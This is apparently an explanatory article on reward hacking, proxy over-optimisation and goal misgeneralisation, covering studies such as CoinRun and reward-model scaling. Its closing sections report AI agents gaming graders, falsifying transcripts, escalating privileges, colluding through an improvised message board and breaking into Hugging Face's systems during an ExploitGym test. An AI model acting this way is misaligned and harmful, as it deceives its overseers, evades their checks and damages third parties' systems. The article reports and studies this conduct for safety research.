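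To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, although its scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. A policy that output the highest-scoring text they found in one of every hundred responses would gain less than 0.03 in average reward at a divergence of 13 nats, whereas the theorem describes large gains at small divergence. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a reward model trained on a different task could have heavier tails.

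### Why a high correlation is not enough

For an agent that acts over many steps, designers can rarely establish how errors are distributed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how people choose proxies. Designers picture ordinary behaviour and choose a measure that correlates with good results in those conditions. In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true reward rises as people spend less time commuting. The proxy is average speed, which is reasonable because ordinary traffic moves faster when commutes take less time.

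Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy. The proxy is *r-correlated* if

r = E[(R̃ − m̃)(R − m)] / (σ̃σ) > 0,

where m and m̃ are the means of the two rewards and σ and σ̃ their standard deviations. All of these, and the expectation E, cover the combinations of state and action that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

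This definition is narrower than the usual one, which requires only that an agent score highly without achieving the intended goal. It excludes measures that never followed the goal and results that are merely mediocre. Whether a case meets the definition depends on the reference policy chosen for comparison, since an agent with serious faults can still beat a poor one.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on correlated proxies in five settings: the traffic simulation, a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions, an insulin-dosing task whose proxy prioritised the cost of insulin, a chatbot with a learned reward, and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot has to water tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing where they all appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between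 rows.

| Setting | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic already on the motorway then moved freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block ramps, so this behaviour had almost no influence on the correlation that had made average speed look like a good proxy.

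The correlation between a proxy and the true reward weights each situation by how often the reference policy encounters it. Suppose the two agree exactly except in one situation, which the reference policy encounters once in a million steps. In that situation the proxy is 100 and the true reward is −100, while elsewhere both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is still 0.98, and a sample of 100,000 steps would miss the exception nine times out of ten. An agent that maximises the proxy and can reach this situation at will would stay there permanently, receiving the worst possible true reward. The correlation mainly reflects situations that are common under the reference policy, and optimisation leads the agent away from them whenever other situations score higher.

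### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

*Over-optimisation* means optimising for a proxy so much that the true result gets worse. Gao and colleagues measured it for reward models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and preferred the answer it scored higher in each pair. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these preferences. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

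They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

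reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it later correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

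Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In a comparison of only two language model sizes, the model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

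Gao and colleagues interpret α as mainly reflecting the regressional effect and β the extremal one. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors value always rises with the score. A proxy might instead learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that errors and value are not independent, because answers with large errors tend to have features people dislike. They also do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy k times on fresh answers along the way would raise the final score by βd log k, assuming for simplicity that α and β stay constant. Retraining would not reduce the regressional effect.

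The experiment measures the gap between a proxy model and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. It would miss an error like the one in the ball-grasping task, where the judges were mistaken.

The problem also occurs with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. That curve had half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

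Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy may depart from the reference policy by at most K nats, and it can draw on M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that its expected gain is at most

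σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average 2pM are relevant, and the best of m normal values exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). Beyond a divergence of about log(pM), moving further from the reference policy brings no benefit that the data can support.

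They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √log M, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels contained no noise. Over that range √log M rises by only about 40 per cent, so even 500 times as much data makes only a modest difference. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when random noise altered a third of the labels. The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact square-root form. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best stopping point for each proxy, which developers cannot do when the true reward is unknown. Their curve therefore shows the most a developer could hope for.

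### Abrupt failure in more capable agents

Smooth curves may let developers predict over-optimisation from small experiments, but perhaps not for agents that can discover new strategies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with faulty reward functions, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues later used. They varied the size of the agent's model, its training time, how finely it could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, agents switched to a different kind of behaviour at a certain level of capability, and true reward dropped sharply.

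A gradual improvement in an agent's skill can cause a sudden drop in the true reward. Suppose that an agent can get a proxy reward of 10 by driving normally, or try a loophole that gives 12 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The loophole becomes the better choice once its probability of success exceeds about 83 per cent. If the agent's success rate at the loophole improves from 80 to 85 per cent, it will switch to the loophole. Its expected proxy reward then rises from 10 to 10.2, while the true reward may fall from 10 to zero. The agent's earlier behaviour would give no warning, because it had no reason to use the loophole before.

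This seems to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that the larger language model did not over-optimise more. The tasks may explain the difference. Their language models gave single answers to many unrelated prompts, so a sudden change on one prompt would disappear in the average. An agent in a traffic simulation has one task, so a single new strategy can change the whole result.

Testing an agent before release does not necessarily rule out a harmful proxy either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents a model in which proxies with catastrophic results exist for a wide class of tests and environments, even where researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment. The result doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a proxy, because the model has no probability distribution over proxies. Assuming that simpler proxies are more likely would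 not fix this, because the choice of formal language for measuring simplicity can make the probability as high or as low as one likes.

### When an imperfect proxy is harmless

The strictest standard for a proxy reward is that, of any two possible policies, the one with the higher proxy reward never has the lower true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and others that a proxy meets this standard only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Practically no proxy in use does, so useful guarantees have to allow some disagreement between the proxy and the true reward.

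A proxy can be corrected for its own unreliability. In the proof by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy for each answer is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. If the set of available answers is independent of their rewards and of the data, any policy based on those comparisons has an expected true reward equal to its expected proxy reward, so optimising the proxy cannot lower the true reward on average. In the calculation with normal errors, the corrected score would be u/2 instead of u. With the heavy-tailed errors, an option with a score of 100 would get a corrected score close to zero. The correction also has to be right for unusual options, and training a neural network on ordinary answers does not guarantee that.

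Laidlaw and colleagues give a condition that covers agents acting over many steps. Let G be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²)χ²)),

where the gain in true reward is also in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It grows very large if the new policy spends much time in situations that are rare under the reference policy, and the theorem doesn't apply if it enters situations that the reference policy never meets. If the right-hand side is above zero, optimisation has done good.

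G cannot exceed √χ², so the guarantee applies once a policy's proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) of the largest gain possible for its divergence. This threshold is about 20 per cent for a correlation of 0.98 and 87 per cent for a correlation of 0.5. In the one-in-a-million example, the agent achieves only 10 per cent, so the guarantee does not apply, and the agent does terribly. To use the test, designers must estimate r, which they can do only by judging the true reward of a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If the sample misses the rare exception, the estimated correlation will be 1 and the agent will appear to pass.

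Designers can also limit the reward itself, which rules out the heavy-tailed case because no error can exceed the limit. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games, for instance, often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can give a moderate loss and a ruinous one the same reward, which is a problem if extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

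## How an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct objective

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is correct, because training compares policies only by the reward they earn in the training situations. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in all of those situations, the reward cannot distinguish between them.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer, Alice, strongly prefers non-stop flights and also likes cheap flights and daytime flights. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. It searches for weights that give the highest score to the flight Alice chose. Her true weights are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, but the assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2.

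| Choice | Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Price 7, non-stop, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| First | Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First | Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second | Price 8, non-stop, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| Second | Price 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second | Price 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights explain both choices, so the assistant does perfectly on its training data. But each time, Alice took the only non-stop flight, which happened to leave at night, so the assistant can learn little from her choices about how she feels about prices and night flights. Suppose it later chooses between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 4 and a night flight priced at 9. It will book the night flight, because the learned weights give that flight a score of 11 and the day flight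 a score of 4. Under Alice's own weights, the night flight scores −12 and the day flight −4.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else, which is a correct objective if the aim is to collect coins. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. During training, an agent trying to run to the right would therefore earn the same reward as one trying to get the coin.

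For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and crossed obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

This is hard to see from the score alone, because the coin often lies in the agent's way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could account for the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. The original agent, however, missed the coin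 less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so the coin may have influenced that agent somewhat.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising its position in only 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level.

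Someone who knows what the possible goals are may need very little information to identify the correct one. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 test levels without any reward. From the images, their program derived two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could pick the correct one by comparing two pictures. After more training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. But the program is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check how it arrived at the right two candidates.

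### Bad guides, shields and needless questions

An agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order later followed a misleading bot through them in the wrong order, even as it collected negative reward. Its developers had not built it to demonstrate this failure. They had trained it with an expert bot that sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order of the spheres. They did not reward it for following, although training included a separate task of predicting where the bot was. Because every bot in training was reliable, following one meant visiting the spheres in the correct order, and the agent had no need to learn to stop following after a negative reward.

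Shah and colleagues trained another agent in a game where it gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster ran into it. Shields earned nothing, but if the agent was carrying one, a collision destroyed the monster and the shield instead of losing the agent a point. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100 steps experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. The first agent had received points for apples and never for shields, so its training contained the information it needed to learn the right goal. It still collected some apples, so its goal was a mix of collecting apples and collecting shields.

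The failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten examples of simple sums. Each sum had two unknown numbers, so the computer in the example was right to ask the user for them before answering. Gopher then correctly handled sums with one or three unknowns. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt described a computer that answers once it knows all the values.

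These experiments are several years old, and the researchers designed most of them to produce the failure, so they provide little evidence of how common it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent and found a milder effect. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but useless objects that looked like goals also influenced its behaviour. This may be because the model had learned from other material to associate keys with progress in games.

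### What decides which goal an agent learns

Training can produce an agent with the wrong goal even if that goal sometimes fails during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a situation *distinguishing* if pursuing the wrong goal there can lose an agent a substantial amount of true reward. Let α be the share of such situations in training, and let the total reward in each situation lie between 0 and 1. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing in ordinary situations and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training can end with this policy. For example, this can happen if ε is 0.02 and α is 0.01, yet the same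 policy could lose all the available reward in a world where every situation is distinguishing.

In their experiments, the share needed varied from task to task, so the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. A simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. Under ordinary training, it learned to look for the cheese itself only when about 10 per cent of levels had it elsewhere. In mazes where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

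Simplicity matters as well, though it is hard to define for a neural network. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, derive a measure of it from an idealised learner. After n samples of experience, this learner favours policies for which

nG + λ log n

is low, leaving aside constants and smaller terms. G is the policy's *regret*, the average reward it loses compared with the best policy, and λ measures its complexity. Early on, a simple policy can win despite its regret. As n grows, the first term comes to dominate, and the learner switches to a more complex policy with less regret.

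Suppose that λ is 10 lower for "run to the right" than for "get the coin", and that "run to the right" loses one point in each level where the coin isn't at the end. If that happens in one level in a hundred, the learner switches to "get the coin" after about 9,100 samples. If it happens in one level in a thousand, the learner switches after about 117,000. If the coin is always at the end, both policies have the same regret, and the learner never switches.

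Elliott and colleagues observed such stages in a small grid world, where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability. It then headed for the corner region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal, even though the cheese wasn't fixed in the corner in most episodes. But a result from one grid world is weak evidence that the theory applies to large networks.

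An agent may also learn to pursue a useful step towards a goal instead of the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting another key was nearly always useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it got stuck trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that key collecting was easier to learn partly because the agent collected keys more often than it received rewards.

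Other preferences come from the network's inductive biases, which are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more, although both teams used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The bias therefore seems to depend on details such as the objects' particular shapes and colours.

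Brown and Young also found that an agent's training history affects the goal it learns. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on two goals in succession. Features of the first goal still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when those features were not part of the second goal. If the two goals shared a feature, its influence grew and the agents learned less about the second goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the two goals could therefore change the result considerably. Brown and Young trained agents in stages because developers train current language models in several stages.

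### Training on the worst cases

If rare situations determine which goal an agent learns, a training method could search for them. Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mixture of situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to minimise the worst-case regret instead:

minimise over π: max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)].

The regret of policy π in situation θ is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), where V(π, θ) is the policy's expected reward and V*(θ) is the highest expected reward any policy could get there. A second program, the *adversary*, selects the situations in which the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent always runs to the corner, the adversary selects mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Selecting for low reward would not work as well, because the adversary could choose unsolvable mazes. Regret is zero in those mazes, since no policy could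 do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out the failure. If the agent can tell which situation it is in, a single policy can act optimally in all of them, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum falls at most ε short of optimal in every situation, and therefore in any mixture of those situations it meets later.

In practice, the adversary kept a store of levels with high estimated regret, and a more advanced version also made small changes to them. In the mazes with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The best version succeeded in all three types of maze at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

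That version calculated the highest possible reward by solving each maze exactly, which developers could not do for most real tasks. The usual substitute is the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in the level. This estimate worked badly in a maze with keys and chests, where the agent rarely got a high reward by chance in distinguishing levels, so the estimate understated its regret there. As a result, the more advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate.

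The method also requires that developers can train the agent in situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct there. When no such levels existed at the start, the adversary could not select any unless its changes happened to create some. The CoinRun reward is correct wherever the coin lies, but a reward model trained on ordinary cases may be wrong in precisely the unusual cases that the adversary selects. The agent would then train intensively on the model's errors.

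### Whether the agent has a goal

Saying that the CoinRun agent learned the goal of moving right may only describe what it did. Any behaviour maximises some reward function, such as one that rewards exactly that behaviour. Many goals also fit the training data equally well, so a goal inferred from training cannot predict behaviour in new conditions. A simple goal that held in all conditions would allow predictions, but nobody has shown that trained networks must have one. Sceptics therefore prefer to say what an agent has tended to do, what they expect it to do next and why.

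In the CoinRun experiment, the agent's network had two outputs: an *actor*, which chose actions, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's choices fit a goal of moving right and the critic's estimates fit a goal of reaching the wall, so it is unclear which of these, if either, was the agent's goal.

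Observers can test the hypothesis that an agent has a goal against a rival explanation. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an observed path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal from a list with how probable it would be if the path came from a *device*, a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of the agent. They tried this on artificial paths in a grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position was far more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the method gave a probability of about 7 per cent that the behaviour was goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, and the result depends on which goals are on the list.

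Brown and Young have stronger evidence, because they tested trained agents on choices that the training had not covered. They placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They then gave every object a score such that the probability of choosing A over B was

1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. They would have done no better than guessing if an agent's choices had been unrelated from one pair to the next. Attributing preferences to an agent in these mazes therefore helped predict new choices as well as describe past ones. The scores need not correspond to anything inside the network, and agents with more complicated tasks may be less consistent.

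### Telling this failure from a badly written objective

An observer can often tell the two failures apart by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original objective. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners scored well, so the fault lay in its objective. An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun earns nothing, so its objective does not favour that behaviour. A low score alone does not show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because an agent that has lost its competence also scores badly. Shah and colleagues therefore require that the agent still be capable of the intended task, for instance that it could perform the task well after a little extra training. It is less clear how low the score has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not low reward.

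This test works only if the objective gives a clear answer in the new conditions. A reward for reaching a yellow line does not settle whether a red line or a yellow gem is the better substitute. Shah and colleagues discuss a harder case, the language model InstructGPT, which was trained on human judgements to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. Perhaps it had seen few harmful requests in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who judged its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this one, in which case the objective was at fault. A flawed objective and a wrongly learned goal occur together when a model learns to cheat from a flawed grader and then cheats on other tasks.

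In CoinRun, whether the fault lies in the objective or in what the agent learned from it depends on levels that the designers never used. If they had carelessly rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level instead of the coin, every training level would have given the same reward at the same moment, and training would have produced the same agent. Researchers would then blame the objective for the same behaviour. The distinction still matters for the repair, because adding levels where the coin lies elsewhere can correct an agent rewarded for the coin but would reinforce the mistake in one rewarded for reaching the end.

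## What current AI agents do when a score stands for the task

Researchers deliberately built faults into small training environments such as CoinRun, and similar faults get in by accident when companies train large language models to act as agents. A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then give it tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. In a coding task, for instance, the program may run the agent's code against a set of tests and give a reward if it passes. This method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, can be used on a very large scale because it doesn't need a human judge for each attempt, but it rewards any attempt that satisfies the program, whether or not it does the intended task.

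### Why broken tasks reward cheating

Some training tasks have no honest solution, because a test contains a mistake, a file is missing or a tool doesn't work. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 technical report that it tries to fix such tasks but cannot easily ensure that every task is solvable, because its training runs are so large and there are many small configuration errors.

Broken tasks can disproportionately influence what an agent learns. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each task, and the algorithm strengthens attempts that score above the average of the ten and weakens those that score below it, as several common methods do. On a solvable task, nine honest attempts and one cheat may all score 1. Every score equals the average, so the algorithm strengthens none of them. On an impossible task, the nine honest attempts score 0 and the cheat scores 1. The average is 0.1, so the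 algorithm strengthens the cheat and weakens the honest attempts, including any in which the agent reported that the task was broken.

OpenAI later found cases of this in its own training runs. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found it could get administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, made an exact copy, and also received a reward. In May 2026, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note in a shared store of software packages asking any other agent to upload the file.

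OpenAI also reviewed the models' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In training runs that contributed to one of its research models, cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems became more frequent as training went on. Most of the cheating was finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that the line between cheating and legitimate work is hard to draw, because developers often want an agent to find shortcuts. A programmer who looks up a known solution online is usually doing the job well, but if an agent does so in a test of its own ability, the test no longer measures that ability.

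### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should have kept the agent away from the internet and other agents.

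Many of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an estimate by ExploitGym's designers that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's grader did not check which weakness an agent had used, so agents may have solved some of the impossible tasks through other weaknesses.

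On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed. Agents were more likely to take part if OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task. METR believes that OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and in their reasoning they assumed that the grader would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to get around it. They tried to replace the target programs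 with easier ones, tamper with the grader and falsify their own transcripts. Some agents risked or ended their own runs to gather information that might help the others.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents found login details that people had exposed on the internet and used them along with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 11 and 13 July they gained control of parts of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. About 700 agents took part. METR counted 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

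OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and linked the activity to the break-in the next day. It had missed an earlier warning on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced that activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

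Retrieving a flag is a reasonable measure of skill at attacking software when an agent is confined to its sandbox. The measure does not account for other people's computers, because the designers assumed that the agent could not reach any. Once that assumption failed, the score gave agents no reason to leave Hugging Face alone. The instructions did include part of the intended goal. They told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used any other approach. In their transcripts, the agents discuss this rule at length, mostly as one more thing that the grader might check. Including the rule therefore led to attempts to appear to comply.

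The incident also partly fits the pattern of an agent meeting new conditions after training. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool when several of them work on parts of one job. It argues that the message board took them outside these conditions, because the agents were working on separate tasks and had found their own channel. But OpenAI also reports that the research model was trained while agents had an improvised message board and unauthorised internet access, and that training rewarded some of this behaviour, so the conditions were probably less new to the model than to its designers.

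### What is known about the agents' motives

METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked. This fits the timing, since the agents could already produce the flags and many were confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. Early accounts said the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI likewise describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, adds in a summary that some agents did join to find solutions to particular tasks, and others to obtain login details or shared equipment. The accounts therefore disagree mainly about how common each reason was, and in all of them the agents were trying to get a passing score.

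The agents that took part in the attack knew that OpenAI would not have wanted it. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that it was unethical and outside their task, but said that it would help the board's research or that they should help their peers. Some agents in the July incident refused to take part. METR (2025) had similarly concluded that earlier models cheated in its tests even though they knew users did not want this.

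The evidence on deception is more mixed. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified results. The falsifications METR found were small trials and easy to notice. When agents explained why they wanted to alter a transcript, they always said it was to fool the automated grader. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although one agent submitted a malicious change to someone else's code with a harmless-looking description.

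These conclusions rest on what the models wrote, and written reasoning can omit what drove a choice. The investigators could not read most of the material themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR found that the model's analysis often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that the report marks every removal that mattered to the conclusions.

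How the agents came to behave this way is even less certain. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigations of such incidents to examine the "motives" behind them and how training had produced those motives. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question about training, as well as whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) also notes that METR's observations do not establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. OpenAI found that training rewarded cheating and that cheating then became more frequent. This is a plausible explanation, but the increase does not show what the same model would have done without the faulty tasks.

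### A model trained on the worst tasks

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to that comparison in August 2026. They trained a version of the company's Claude Opus model on the worst training environments they could find and compared it with the ordinary Opus. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the altered model, which the researchers called Hacker Opus, hacked when they simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, and they collected dozens of other examples of it cheating on tests.

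In tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, and refused to escape to the internet when someone tried to persuade it. But the researchers could get it to do both by telling it that they would grade the result and making a grader clearly visible. Its misconduct spread from its training tasks mostly to other tasks that looked graded.

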